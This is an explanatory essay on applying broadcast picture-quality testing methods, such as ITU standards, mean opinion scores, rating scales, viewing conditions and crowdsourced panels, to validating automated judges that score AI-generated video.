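# Lessons from broadcast quality testing for validating automated judges of generated video

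## Television picture tests and automated judges of generated video

An automated judge of generated video is a program that scores short clips in place of human viewers. Developers use these judges to compare and train video generators, which are models that make video from text, images or other video. If a judge scores generator A higher than generator B, when should anyone believe that viewers would agree, and when may B's developers train it on the judge's scores?

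Television engineers faced a version of this problem long before anyone generated video. They had to compare codecs, the programs that compress video for transmission and decompress it at the other end, and viewers' opinions decided which was better. From the late 1980s they also tried to write programs that would predict those opinions. They worked out how to collect picture ratings from people, how far to trust those ratings and how to check a program against them. Much of this applies to generated video. The largest exception is comparing a picture with its undamaged original, because a generated clip usually has none.

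### How a television picture test works

Engineers begin a test with source clips, which are the best-quality footage they can get. They pass each source clip through every system under test, which may be a codec, a transmission link or a longer chain of processing. Ten source clips and six systems therefore produce 60 processed clips. A panel of raters watches these in random order and grades each one, and the engineers average the grades.

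The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, sets out the rules for such tests in a standard called BT.500. Under the current edition, *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023), a test usually needs at least 15 raters, none of whom should have been closely involved in developing the system being tested. A session should last no more than half an hour. The common scale has five grades: 5 for excellent, 4 for good, 3 for fair, 2 for poor and 1 for bad. In absolute category rating (ACR), raters see one clip at a time and choose one of the five grades. In pair comparison, they see two clips and say which is better. In double-stimulus methods, they see both the original and the processed clip. In one such method, raters know which clip is the original and grade how annoying the damage to the other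 is. In another, they don't know which is the original, so they grade both, and the engineers keep only the difference between the grades. ITU does not recommend any one method above the rest.

The average of the grades that a clip received is its mean opinion score (MOS). If N raters give the grades u₁, u₂, …, u_N, then

MOS = (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N) / N.

If four raters give a clip 4, 4, 5 and 5, its mean opinion score (MOS) is 4.5. A system's score is the average MOS of all its clips. A different panel would have produced a slightly different mean, so the ITU asks for a 95% confidence interval beside every mean to show how far it might move with a very large panel.

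### Why engineers wanted a program instead

A panel of viewers takes time and money, and it can't monitor every live broadcast link. Margaret Pinson recounts the US search for an alternative in *Improved Methods for Video Quality Subjective Testing*, a set of pages from the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences, a US government laboratory. In the 1980s, broadcasters checked their analog links by pointing a camera at a printed test chart. The chart did not work for early digital video, where the damage depends heavily on what is in the scene and changes from moment to moment. Research on a replacement began as a line in the US Department of Commerce's 1989 budget and first aimed to produce a measure that could run in real time on a service already in use.

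Engineers call the scores from such a program "objective" and the scores from a panel "subjective". The terms are a little misleading, since an objective score matters here only to the extent that it predicts the subjective one.

The simplest program of this kind computes the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). It subtracts the processed clip from the original pixel by pixel, squares the differences and averages them to get the mean squared error (MSE). For pixel values that run from 0 to 255,

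PSNR = 10 log₁₀ (255² / MSE),

so a smaller difference gives a higher score. PSNR is a full-reference judge, which means that it compares a clip with its undamaged original. A no-reference judge has only the clip. Between them are reduced-reference judges, which use a small set of measurements from the original; an engineer can send these down a narrow channel to the place where the damaged picture arrives.

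The task is harder than the formula suggests, even when the original is available. A picture shifted sideways by a few pixels looks the same to a viewer but produces a large pixel-by-pixel error. Pinson reports that nearly half of the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' work on reduced-reference measures went into finding and removing differences that people cannot see. The ITU's BT.500 still warns that computed measures may not fully characterize a system, so engineers need to supplement them with a panel of viewers.

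### Checking a program against a panel

To check a program, engineers run it on clips that a panel has already rated and see how well its scores agree with the panel's, usually by calculating a correlation. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation measures how closely they agree in rank order. Both run from -1 to 1. The Video Quality Experts Group (VQEG), an international body formed in 1997 to evaluate such programs, used both in its first trial. Its *Final Report from the Video Quality Experts Group* (2000) uses Pearson correlation to measure the accuracy of a program's predictions and Spearman correlation to measure whether the predictions rise when the human scores rise.

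The two can disagree about which judge is better. Here are invented scores for four clips from two judges, X and Y, which happen to use a scale from 0 to 100:

| | MOS | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip 1 | 1.5 | 10 | 20 |
| Clip 2 | 2.5 | 20 | 30 |
| Clip 3 | 3.5 | 30 | 45 |
| Clip 4 | 4.5 | 100 | 44 |
| Pearson correlation with MOS | | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Spearman correlation with MOS | | 1.00 | 0.80 |

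Judge X ranks all four clips correctly but greatly exaggerates clip 4's lead. Judge Y's scores lie closer to a straight line and have the higher Pearson correlation, but they place clip 3 above clip 4 and so identify the wrong clip as best. Four clips are far too few for a real comparison.

### The standards and their editions

Three ITU standards cover this work. One of them, BT.500, governs tests of television pictures. The ITU first issued it in 1974, and edition 15 dates from May 2023.

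P.910 covers tests of multimedia video, which people watch on computers and phones as well as televisions. According to Pinson, the techniques in both BT.500 and P.910 were obsolete by 2014 because they did not reflect the move from cathode ray tubes to digital monitors and mobile devices. ITU put experimental methods for the new screens into a separate standard, P.913. Once experts had gained confidence in those methods, ITU merged P.913 into P.910, along with P.911, which covered sound and picture combined. Pinson now describes P.910 as suitable for most modern video systems, and BT.500 as focused on broadcasters, who use much higher bandwidths and more bits per pixel. P.910 is the closer fit for generated clips that people will watch on a laptop or phone.

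ITU approved a new edition of *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* on 29 July 2026, but only ITU members can open the text, and the public summary does not list what changed. Anyone can download the previous edition, from 2023, which ITU now marks as superseded. A laboratory that is not an ITU member has little choice but to work from the 2023 text, and it should state the edition when it reports its results.

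The current edition of ITU's P.1401, *Methods, metrics and procedures for statistical evaluation* (2020), sets out a statistical framework for testing programs that predict the quality of speech, sound or video against human judgments. Its three measures are Pearson correlation, the size of the prediction error and the outlier ratio, which is the share of clips on which the program is far off. It also includes tests of whether the difference between two programs is statistically significant. The three measures do not include Spearman correlation, which is common in research on generated video.

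### A clip without an original

In a television test, the source clip is both the input to the system and the standard for its output. A video generator's input is not a full standard for its output. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Video Generation Models*, a survey of how developers adjust generators after their main training, distinguish three settings. A text-to-video generator starts from a written prompt, so there is no source picture to compare with the output. Two excellent clips of a dog running along a beach may have hardly a pixel in common, so the PSNR between them would be meaningless. An image-to-video generator starts from a still picture, usually the first frame. A program can check that frame in the output, but nothing in the input determines how the dog should run. In video-to-video editing, the generator should keep the layout and motion of a source clip while it changes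 something else, so a comparison with the source can at least detect damage to the parts that were meant to stay.

A judge of generated video has to work mostly without a reference, and television engineers had the least success with this kind of judge. BT.500 lists six ITU standards for computed picture quality, all of which need the original or a reduced version of it. After one of its trials, VQEG reported that ITU would not pursue a no-reference standard because the programs performed too poorly. A later trial for high-definition television, which finished in 2010, reached no verdict on no-reference models because all of them were withdrawn, according to VQEG's *High Definition Television (HDTV)*. The networks inside today's judges are far more capable than those old programs, but the record is still a reason to ask for evidence from each new judge, since a no-reference judge has to rely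 on a built-in standard of what a good clip looks like.

The lack of an original video affects human ratings much less than automated metrics, because absolute category rating and pair comparison both work without one. The panel does lose a control. In a television test, every system processes the same source clips, so a rater's fondness for dogs or dislike of football affects all systems alike. Video generators each create their own scenes, so a high grade may reflect a pleasant scene as much as a well-made picture, and engineers cannot easily separate the two. ITU's P.910 allows for this to some extent, since its purposes include tests that mix the effects of the device and the material.

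### The judges now in use

Four kinds of automated judge are common in work on generated video.

A distribution distance compares a whole set of generated clips with a set of real ones, so it does not score individual clips. The best known, Fréchet Video Distance, uses a video-recognition network to turn each clip into a list of numbers, then measures how far apart the two sets are in their average and spread. A smaller distance counts as better.

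Multi-part benchmarks break quality into several questions, each with its own measurement. The widely used VBench scores 16 dimensions, including flicker and whether the main subject keeps its appearance from frame to frame.

A trained scorer is a network fitted to human ratings or choices so that it predicts how people would judge a new clip. Developers call it a reward model when they use it to guide a generator's training.

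The remaining kind is a prompted vision-language model, a general-purpose model that takes in pictures and text. The user gives it a clip, or frames from one, and a written question, such as whether the clip matches its prompt, then reads the score from the answer. Building this judge doesn't require collecting ratings, but testing whether it works still does.

Kumar, Bhandari and Maragatham (2025), in *Bridging Text and Video Generation*, a survey of text-to-video models up to early 2025, find that computed measures make large comparisons possible but often miss visual realism, the match between clip and prompt, and coherence over time. They want standard protocols that combine such measures with human evaluation. The failings they list are distinct, so a judge may be good at detecting flicker but poor at noticing that a dog has five legs, and a single correlation for "quality" can hide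 the difference.

### Describing a clip, ranking systems, steering training

Whether a judge is good enough depends on what its user means to do with the score.

The least demanding use is to describe one clip, for instance to pick out the obvious failures among ten thousand. An error of half a grade does little harm there, but the grade still needs careful interpretation because human grades depend on the other clips in the test. The ITU warns against reading the results of most methods in absolute terms. It cites a study by four laboratories in which a test of mainly lightly damaged pictures could lower the ratings of a given picture, and a test of mainly badly damaged ones could raise them. The laboratories compared three methods, not including absolute category rating, and found the effect in two. If the effect also occurs with absolute category rating, a scorer trained on ratings from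 a test full of bad clips will give generous grades to mediocre ones.

Random errors matter less when a judge ranks systems, because they average out over many clips. Suppose a judge's random errors are typically half a grade per clip. Over 400 independent clips from one generator, the error in the average shrinks to about 0.5/√400, or 0.025 of a grade. But suppose the judge also adds 0.2 of a grade to any clip with slow, smooth motion, and generator A makes mostly slow clips while generator B does not. Using more clips will not remove A's advantage, so if viewers put B ahead by 0.1, the judge may still put A ahead. Trusting a ranking therefore requires evidence that the judge's average error is about the same for each system. A good correlation with viewers' grades over a mixed set of clips does not provide that evidence.

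Using a judge to train a generator requires still more validation, because the clips change in response to the score. If slow motion earns an extra 0.2, training can push the generator to make everything slow, and a small flaw in the judge can become a conspicuous habit in the generator. Researchers call it reward hacking when training raises the judge's score without raising the quality that the score was meant to measure. Li and colleagues point out that reliable human guidance on motion and other properties that unfold over time is scarce and expensive, so video developers fall back on substitute measures and learned evaluators that may introduce their own bias. Comparing the judge with human ratings from before the training covers only the clips that the generator made then, so the developers of B would need ratings of clips made after training to know whether viewers think B has improved.

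## Choosing the clips, the question and the rating scale

Before recruiting raters, an experimenter has to decide which clips to show, what to ask about them and what scale to offer. A bigger panel cannot make up for a poor decision. For example, fifty people who grade only easy clips will give very precise grades for those clips, but their grades won't show how people would rate harder ones.

### Ordinary and difficult material

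The ITU's BT.500 standard recommends testing overall performance with clips that are "critical but not unduly so". Such clips strain the system under test, as a cheering crowd or rippling water strains a codec, but could still belong to a normal day's programs. Where performance depends on the scene, the standard sets a minimum of four clips, for example two definitely critical and two moderately critical.

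The ITU's reason is that experimenters can allow for difficult material when they interpret the results, but cannot extrapolate from easy material. Some digital systems keep their quality high over a wide range of footage and degrade only outside it, so experimenters can't tell from a good score on easy clips where quality will start to drop.

The same is true of prompts. Suppose that generator A averages 4.2 on ordinary prompts and 2.0 on difficult ones, while generator B averages 4.0 and 3.0. A test with only ordinary prompts puts A slightly ahead and gives no hint of its collapse. A test with both kinds lets the experimenter work out what users would see if a share p of their prompts were difficult:

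A: 4.2 × (1 − p) + 2.0 × p

B: 4.0 × (1 − p) + 3.0 × p

B scores higher than A when more than one prompt in six is difficult. If half the test prompts are difficult, the unweighted averages are 3.1 for A and 3.5 for B, which would mislead someone whose users rarely ask for anything hard. The experimenter should therefore report the two groups of prompts separately and weight them afterwards.

BT.500 describes a systematic version of this calculation, which the ITU calls a failure characteristic. Engineers first find a formula that ranks footage by difficulty. They apply it to a large sample of ordinary programs to learn how common each level of difficulty is, and have a panel rate the system's output at several levels. Combining the two results shows how often the system will reach each grade. A developer with a log of real prompts could do much the same, but would have trouble ranking the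 prompts by difficulty. The detail and movement in footage indicate fairly well how hard it will be for a codec. Difficulty is harder to predict for a generator, which may render a storm at sea beautifully but fail on a prompt for two dogs where only one should sit.

*UI2V-Bench* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) contains about 500 pairs of an image and a prompt, designed to catch failures of this kind. In one prompt, the dog on the left must sit down while the dog on the right remains still, so the generator has to use the dogs' positions to pick the right one. Such prompts are useful for finding weaknesses, and BT.500 also recommends material that is critical in one specific attribute for this purpose. But they are a poor basis for predicting what a typical user will think.

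*TREND-10K* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 10,000 rated clips, combines ordinary and difficult prompts. Jia and colleagues generated 1,062 of the clips themselves. They based some of the prompts on the subjects of popular YouTube videos and, after a discussion among experts, designed others around vigorous movement, intricate interactions between objects and professional camera work.

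### Prompts and seeds

A codec normally produces the same output each time it processes a clip with the same settings. A video generator usually starts from random noise, which is fixed by a number called the seed, so one prompt can yield many different clips. Experimenters should choose the number of seeds before they see any output, use the same number for every generator and keep the failed clips in the test. If one team submits the best of ten clips and another submits its first, the ratings will partly reflect how many clips each team had to choose from.

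Experimenters also have to divide their clips between prompts and seeds. Say that a generator's quality varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5 grades, and between seeds for the same prompt with a standard deviation of 0.4. With P prompts and S seeds for each, and leaving aside disagreement between raters, the typical error in the generator's average is

√(0.5² / P + 0.4² / (P × S)).

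A set of 40 clips gives an error of 0.10 if it uses 40 prompts with one seed each, and 0.17 if it uses 10 prompts with four seeds each. Adding prompts is therefore a better use of raters' time than adding seeds, unless the experimenter wants to know how often the generator fails on a particular prompt.

### The same clip in two sessions

A grade depends partly on the other clips in the session, so BT.500 recommends that every session cover the full range of quality. An experimenter who can't supply that range should add anchors, which are clips from the extremes of the scale. In direct anchoring, the experimenter shows raters the anchors as examples of the extremes. In indirect anchoring, the experimenter scatters them through the session without identifying them. For generated video, output from an old generator could serve as the low anchor and good camera footage as the high one.

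Suppose two laboratories both rate clips P, Q and R. The first mixes them with clips from weak generators, and the second mixes them with clips from strong ones.

| | Grade among weak clips | Grade among strong clips |
|---|---|---|
| Clip P | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Clip Q | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Clip R | 4.4 | 3.6 |

Clip Q is better than "fair" in one laboratory and worse than "fair" in the other, although not a pixel of it has changed.

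A developer now pools the two studies to train a judge. Clip S appeared only in the first study and scored 3.9. Clip T appeared only in the second and scored 3.3, so the judge learns that S is better. The three shared clips suggest the opposite. Their grades fit the line

grade among strong clips = 0.9 × grade among weak clips − 0.36,

which means that S would have scored about 3.15 among the strong clips, below T. The judge may pick up a worse habit too. If the weak generators all made low-resolution clips, it can learn to add something to the grade of any low-resolution clip. Testing it on other clips from the same two studies won't expose the error, because their grades contain the same shift. Generators have improved so quickly that studies a year or two apart are likely to differ in just this way.

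Clips shared between tests can make pooled scores comparable, because scores are relative. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency that includes the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences, expects two laboratories that run the same test to reproduce the order of the clips and the relative distances between their scores, but not the scores themselves. Its researchers have used clips common to several datasets to put the datasets on a single scale.

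Jia and colleagues used a more expensive method, having their own raters grade older clips again. They drew 3,000 of their 10,000 clips from two older collections and used the old scores only to pick clips evenly from five levels of quality. They also divided the 10,000 clips at random into ten groups, each with the same proportion of old and new material, so that raters in different groups saw a similar range. A developer who can neither re-rate old clips nor find clips shared between studies can still train a judge on comparisons within each study. A shift in scores between studies doesn't affect these comparisons, as long as it doesn't change the order of the clips.

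A narrow range of quality causes a separate problem because small differences are hard to detect. According to VQEG's *Publications and Software*, the programs in the group's first trial were difficult to tell apart because each dataset covered a narrow range. The ITU's P.913 standard, now part of P.910, compensates with more raters. It recommends at least 24 in a controlled room but 35 when the range is narrow, according to Pinson and Janowski's *A New Subjective Audiovisual & Video Quality Testing Recommendation* (2014).

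### Four rating methods and their costs

If six programs each edit the same 20 source clips, each of the 120 edited clips has an original, so the experimenter can choose any of the four main methods.

Absolute category rating (ACR) catches flaws viewers can see without a comparison, such as flicker or a melting hand. According to *Comparison of the Methods*, a guide on the website of the French research institute IRISA, ACR does not test fidelity to the source. If a program turns a red coat blue without being asked, and the blue coat looks good, viewers may still give the clip a high grade.

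The double-stimulus impairment scale (DSIS) tests fidelity. Raters know which version is the original and grade the damage in the other from 5 (imperceptible) to 1 (very annoying). Because they have just seen the original, they can notice small departures from it. But the scale has no grade for a clip that looks better than its original.

In the double-stimulus continuous quality-scale method (DSCQS), raters mark both versions on a continuous line without knowing which is the original, so the edited version can score higher. In the four-laboratory study that the ITU cites, DSCQS also showed no context effect, while DSIS showed the strongest and a comparison method showed a weaker one. VQEG chose DSCQS for its first trial because of its reliability in this respect (*Subjective Test Plan*, 1999).

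In pair comparison, as used here, raters compare two edited versions of the same source. They may pick one or use a seven-step scale from "much worse" to "much better". This can separate two programs that would both get a 4 under ACR, but it can't show whether either is good. The number of pairs also grows quickly, since n programs make n(n − 1)/2 pairs for each source, or 15 pairs for six programs.

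The table applies typical BT.500 timings for ten-second clips to this example. It leaves out breaks and training.

| Method | Time per judgment | Judgments | Time for one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACR | 23 seconds | 120 | 46 minutes |
| DSIS, each pair shown once | 28 to 34 seconds | 120 | 56 to 68 minutes |
| DSCQS, each pair shown twice | 54 to 60 seconds | 120 | 108 to 120 minutes |
| Pair comparison, clips shown in turn | 33 seconds | 300 | 165 minutes |

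Experimenters can reduce the work of pair comparison by dividing the pairs among raters or using only a sample of them. ACR with a hidden reference can replace the double-stimulus methods and takes less work. Raters grade the originals along with the processed clips, without knowing which are the originals, and the experimenter calculates the difference between each original's score and that of its processed version. Pinson and Janowski note that VQEG used this method successfully, and that experimenters can use the same ratings to test both full-reference and no-reference judges.

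Text-to-video generation has no original video, so experimenters cannot use DSIS, and DSCQS and the hidden reference method have no score for the original from which to calculate a difference. Camera footage of a similar scene could stand in for the original, but the difference would then partly reflect which scene the rater preferred. That leaves ACR and pair comparison, with each pair showing two generators' responses to the same prompt.

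Losing DSCQS matters because ACR has no comparable protection against context effects. BT.500 notes that when each clip is shown once, the results depend strongly on the order of the clips. Its remedy is to show the whole set three times in different orders, discard the first round of grades and average the other two. This takes 45 seconds per clip instead of 23. When a few generators are close in quality, it may be better to spend that time on pair comparisons and use ACR only to check whether the leading clips are actually good.

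### Five grades or a slider

Pinson and Janowski describe two studies that compared five-level rating scales with longer and continuous ones. The continuous scales had more levels than people could tell apart. Adding levels did not make the mean opinion score (MOS) more accurate or its confidence interval narrower, and it made rating slower and more tiring. BT.500 cites a study that favored an 11-grade numerical scale when raters have no reference, but that study compared it with graphic and ratio scales, so it is weak evidence against five grades. The 2023 edition of the ITU's P.910 lists extra levels among the "controversial changes" to its methods, along with letting raters watch a clip again.

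The words attached to the grades seem to matter little. Pinson and Janowski cite a review of listening tests that found negligible differences between labeled and unlabeled scales, perhaps because people ignore the words and treat the steps as equal.

### One overall score

For *CamWorldQA*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected ratings for generators that re-create the scene in an existing video as a moving camera would see it. They gave six generators 20 videos filmed with nearly static cameras and asked for six camera movements for each video, which produced 720 clips. Eighteen raters graded all of them.

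Each screen showed the original video, labeled as such, beside three unnamed candidates in random order. Raters had to watch all four before the rating sliders unlocked. They then gave each candidate one overall score from 1.0 to 5.0, in steps of 0.1, and could replay the clips before submitting. Their instructions were to weigh together whether the viewpoint was plausible and stable, whether the motion was smooth, and whether the main subject stayed complete and unchanged.

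The original lets raters check that the generator has kept the same person and room. They can't use it as a standard for the whole picture, because the new camera is supposed to move. Showing three candidates together makes it easier to compare generators, but each candidate's score may depend on the other two. Anyone who copies this layout should vary which generators share a screen.

Li and colleagues then rescaled the scores so that each rater's average is 50. The six generators' means run from 36.2 to 61.9 and, as this method implies, average almost exactly 50. If six better generators joined the test, all the existing scores would fall. Researchers therefore can't directly pool a CamWorldQA score of 60 with scores of 60 from another study.

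The single score also doesn't show the reasons behind it. One example clip, in which a dancer has frozen and part of a wall is missing, scored 40. Another, in which two bears move naturally but look blurred, scored 50. Nobody can tell from the 40 how much the raters minded each of the two flaws. A judge trained on these scores learns to predict the raters' overall rating, which is enough for ranking generators but gives a developer little idea of what to fix.

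### Separate scores

TREND-10K mixes camera footage, animation and generated clips, and Jia and colleagues gave raters the same instructions for all three. Raters gave each clip three whole-number scores from 1 to 5. The technical score covers clarity, noise, smooth playback and stability over time. The aesthetic score covers composition, light, color and appeal. The third score measures how strongly the clip looks AI-generated, and a high value does not mean poor quality.

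The instructions tell raters how to handle awkward cases. If a knife cuts a piece of fruit in half and three pieces appear, raters should not lower the technical score as long as the picture stays stable, but they can raise the AI score. They should also ignore a watermark that names a generator, because the AI score concerns how the clip looks, not where it came from. These rules let a developer test whether, among clips that people gave the same technical score, an automated judge gives lower scores to the ones that look generated.

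Jia and colleagues also used the AI score to sort the training clips. They trained one version of a judge on 5,772 clips with the weakest AI traces and another on 2,001 clips with strong ones. The second version did better on a separate benchmark of generated video despite its smaller training set, with Pearson and Spearman correlations of about 0.79, against 0.74 and 0.76 for the first. It did worse on ordinary videos uploaded by users, at about 0.72 against 0.80. Since most clips in TREND-10K have weak AI traces, a judge's correlation over the whole collection mainly reflects how well it handles clips without strong traces.

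Asking about technical and aesthetic quality separately does not guarantee independent scores. The two scores have a Spearman correlation of 0.815, and Jia and colleagues conclude that technical quality strongly influences how attractive a clip seems. That is plausible, but the same people gave both scores in the same sitting, so a general liking for a clip could have raised both. Giving the two questions to different raters would help distinguish these explanations.

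TREND-10K has no scores for how well a clip matches its prompt, since camera footage has no prompt, so it can't be used to validate a judge meant to measure that match.

Zhang and colleagues divided the question much further. Their raters saw the prompt and the input image and gave each clip 19 separate scores. These scores showed that their automated judge was weak at assessing attribute binding, which means animating the person or object that the prompt describes. Its Spearman correlation with the raters was only 0.36 for attribute binding, compared with 0.73 for both spatial understanding and reasoning. The average of 0.62 across their four main categories would have hidden this weakness.

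Most raters probably can't keep nineteen scores separate. A reasonable minimum for text-to-video is three scores, for picture quality, motion and match to the prompt, plus an overall score if the judge produces one. Raters don't need the prompt to grade picture quality and motion, so the experimenter can hide it until they have graded both. Otherwise they may mark down a sharp, smooth clip for sharpness because it shows the wrong animal.

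## Controlling what raters and judges see

After choosing the clips, the question and the scale, the experimenter has to decide how raters will view the clips. A flaw that is obvious on a studio monitor may be invisible on a phone in a sunny room. An automated judge has viewing conditions too, because the software that runs it usually passes on only some of a clip's frames and often shrinks them first. If raters could see a flaw that the judge could not, these settings may explain a poor correlation between their scores.

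### The room and the screen

The ITU's BT.500 standard describes a laboratory viewing environment for checking systems critically and a home environment that represents a living room. The ITU made the home environment slightly more demanding than a typical living room.

| | Laboratory | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Room light | Low | 200 lux falling on the screen |
| Peak luminance of the screen | 70 to 250 cd/m² | 70 to 500 cd/m² |
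| Black level, as a share of peak luminance | At most 0.02 | At most 0.02 |
| Wall behind the screen, as a share of peak luminance | About 0.15 | No value given |

Luminance, in candelas per square meter (cd/m²), measures how bright a surface looks. If a laboratory screen's white measures 200 cd/m², its black should measure no more than 4 cd/m² and the wall behind it about 30 cd/m². The limit on black matters because room light reflecting off the screen turns black to gray and hides detail in shadows. The wall should match the color of the screen's reference white, since a colored surround changes how people see the colors in the picture. Dark, matte surfaces elsewhere in the room keep stray light off the screen.

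Experimenters should also check the screen. The ITU recommends setting brightness and contrast with a test signal under the lighting raters will have, and measuring a consumer television's resolution at the center and the corners. On an LCD, dimming the backlight is better than scaling down the picture signal, which would leave fewer distinct shades.

The standard's strongest wording is about motion. Many televisions insert invented frames between the real ones to make movement look smoother, and the ITU calls it vital to turn off all such processing. Smoothing could hide a stutter in a generated video, or distort a fast-moving hand that the generator rendered correctly. Other picture enhancement should also be off unless it is the subject of the test.

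The half-hour limit on sessions also helps because tired raters miss things. The ITU asks experimenters to vary the order of the clips between sessions so that tiredness doesn't always count against the same systems.

### Viewing distance

BT.500 offers two ways to choose the viewing distance. The preferred viewing distance is based on where people choose to sit. The design viewing distance is the distance at which one pixel spans one arc-minute (a sixtieth of a degree), about the finest detail a person with 20/20 vision can make out.

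The second distance follows from simple geometry. If a picture has L lines and the viewer sits d picture heights away, one pixel spans about 1/(L × d) radians. A radian is about 3,438 arc-minutes, so

pixel size in arc-minutes ≈ 3,438 / (L × d).

Setting this to 1 gives 3.2 picture heights for 1080p video, which has 1,080 lines, and 1.6 for 4K, which has 2,160.

A phone turned sideways might show a picture 7 cm high. At 35 cm from the eye, it is five picture heights away, and a 1080p pixel spans 3,438 / (1,080 × 5), or about 0.64 arc-minutes. A defect has to be more than one and a half pixels wide to reach one arc-minute, so fine shimmer in hair or fabric disappears. A 720p pixel spans 0.95 arc-minutes on the same phone, so raters may see little difference between 720p and 1080p output from different generators.

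A phone is still the right screen for predicting what phone users will think. But a judge trained only on phone ratings would learn not to mark videos down for shimmering hair, and its developer might then use that judge to pick a generator for television.

### One test in ten places

Pinson, Janowski and colleagues (2012) examined how much this control matters in *The Influence of Subjects and Environment on Audiovisual Subjective Tests*, running the same test in ten settings. Six laboratories in four countries showed people the same 60 clips, with sound, and used the same software and five-grade scale. Six settings were controlled rooms, including a sound-isolation chamber. The others were two cafeterias, a hallway and a patio. The screens ranged from a 7-inch tablet to a 42-inch monitor.

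The mean scores from any two settings had a Pearson correlation between 0.93 and 0.99. The lowest correlations all involved a cafeteria that closed unexpectedly, leaving only nine raters. The number of raters mattered most, followed by differences of opinion between people. Lighting, background noise, wall color and monitor calibration had little effect.

Clips were harder to tell apart in public places, where it took 22 raters to distinguish about as many pairs as 15 could in a controlled room. Pinson and colleagues extrapolated from this to recommend 24 raters in a controlled room and 35 in a public place.

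The absolute scores were less stable. People using a tablet in a cafeteria rated clips 0.47 of a grade higher on average than people using a monitor in a black-walled laboratory, although the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.96. Each setting had different people, which may account for part of the gap.

Two other comparisons involved many of the same people. Eighteen raters scored clips in the black-walled laboratory and, a week later, on a laptop on the patio in bright sunlight. The laboratory and patio groups gave nearly identical scores. The 25 people who used the tablet in the cafeteria also rated the clips on a professional monitor in a laboratory, and the published line fits imply that a middling clip scored about 0.2 higher on the tablet. The patio result suggests that the tablet caused this difference rather than the cafeteria, but this is uncertain because the device and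 the place changed together.

These findings don't justify testing every generator in an uncontrolled setting such as a patio. The clips had only 480 lines and ranged from nearly unwatchable to good, so raters did not need ideal conditions to tell most of them apart. Pinson and colleagues note that the controlled rooms specified in BT.500 let people see very small differences. Raters may need such a room to compare two generators that differ only in skin texture.

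### Rankings and absolute scores

A later study, *Impact of Camera Pixel Count and Monitor Resolution Perceptual Image Quality* (Saad, Pinson and colleagues, 2015), isolated the effect of the screen. Its dataset, Consumer Content Resolution and Image Quality (CCRIQ), contains photographs of 18 scenes from 23 cameras. Raters at three laboratories graded them on two identical 28-inch monitors placed side by side, one set to high definition (HD, 1,080 lines) and the other to 4K. Each rater graded every photograph in one of two pools on both monitors, so differences between raters can't explain differences in grades between the screens.

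The photographs' mean scores on the HD and 4K monitors had a correlation of 0.979. Pinson (2023), in *The Precision and Repeatability of Media Quality Comparisons*, looked for pairs in which one photograph was significantly better than the other on the HD monitor but significantly worse on the 4K one. One pool had no such pairs, and in the other they made up 0.02% of pairs. However, photographs that scored 3 or more in HD scored about 0.2 higher on average in 4K, while Saad and colleagues found no significant difference for those that scored below 3.

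Changing the screen changed the absolute scores but not the ranking. Suppose a company decides to release a generator once its clips average 4.0. If video behaves like these photographs, a generator that averages 3.9 on HD monitors might average 4.1 on 4K ones, so it could pass only because the company bought new monitors. Comparing generator A's score from an HD test with generator B's from a 4K test would likewise favor B. Subtracting 0.2 from every 4K score would not fix this, because the poorer pictures did not score higher on 4K. It is safer to show the same raters clips from both generators on the same screens.

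Even a ranking can become less reliable on a small enough screen. In *Learning Flexible Generalization in Video Quality Assessment*, Safonov and Vatolin (2026) collected about 250,000 comparisons of compressed clips from nearly 10,000 people on more than 300 Android models. They calculated scores separately for the smallest quarter of screens, the middle half and the largest quarter. Agreement with scores from large desktop screens rose steadily with screen size. This fits the arc-minute calculation, since two clips that differ only in fine detail tie when viewers can't see that detail.

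The screen's effect on ratings probably depends on the type of flaw. Safonov and Vatolin observe that quality ratings of amateur footage, which has camera shake and faded colors, stay fairly consistent across screens. In generated video, a hand with six fingers should also be visible on most phones.

### Raters on unknown screens

Many developers of video generators recruit raters online and never see the rooms where they watch the videos. In *A crowdsourcing approach to video quality assessment*, Naderi and Cutler (2022) built an online version of the ITU's P.910 tests that replaces laboratory instruments with small tasks for the raters.

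Before testing eyesight, the program has to measure how large a pixel is on the rater's screen. The rater holds a credit card against the screen and adjusts a picture until it is the same size as the card. The program then draws broken rings of the right size, and the rater says where the gaps are. Two color plates test for color blindness.

To check screen brightness and room light, raters count faint shapes in a grid of gray squares. The shapes differ from their background by only four of 256 gray levels, so a dim screen or a bright window can hide them. Raters who miscount can adjust the screen or the lighting and try again. They get no feedback on a second grid, and the experimenter later discards submissions with a wrong count.

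Another task checks whether raters are sitting one and a half screen heights away, as the program asks. It shows them pairs of images, one of each pair slightly blurred. Some blurs are visible only to raters who sit too close, and others are visible even to those who sit too far away, so the answers indicate roughly where the rater is sitting. At one and a half screen heights, a 1080p pixel spans about 2.1 arc-minutes, so these raters may notice finer defects than people at the ITU's design distance would.

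The program also controls playback. It downloads each clip in full before showing it, so a slow connection can't cause stuttering. It plays clips full-screen, requires raters to watch to the end and records how long playback took.

Naderi and Cutler compared their crowd's scores with those from two of VQEG's laboratory tests of high-definition television. They repeated one of these tests on five separate days, with new raters each time. On average, 71% of submissions per run passed all the filters, including those for careless raters. They conclude that the crowd's scores were accurate and highly reproducible, and that they agreed more closely with the laboratory's when the full set of checks was used. Their evidence comes from compressed and badly transmitted television, so a developer should still have a laboratory panel rate a sample of the generated clips.

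Some studies have found that not knowing which screens raters use matters little. In *Large-Scale Study of Perceptual Video Quality* (2018), scores from raters using the two most common display resolutions had a Spearman correlation of 0.95, and scores from groups at different reported viewing distances had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. A developer can run the same check by recording each rater's device and comparing the groups' scores. Safonov and Vatolin built a model that estimates a clip's score for a given screen size, resolution, brightness, room light and type of display.

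### The frames a judge receives

A five-second clip at 24 frames per second has 120 frames. A judge that samples two frames per second receives every twelfth frame, or ten in total. If a face deforms for a quarter of a second, or six frames, the sample has an even chance of missing it. It will miss a one-frame glitch 11 times out of 12. At eight frames per second, the sample is certain to include the deformed face but will still miss the one-frame glitch two times out of three.

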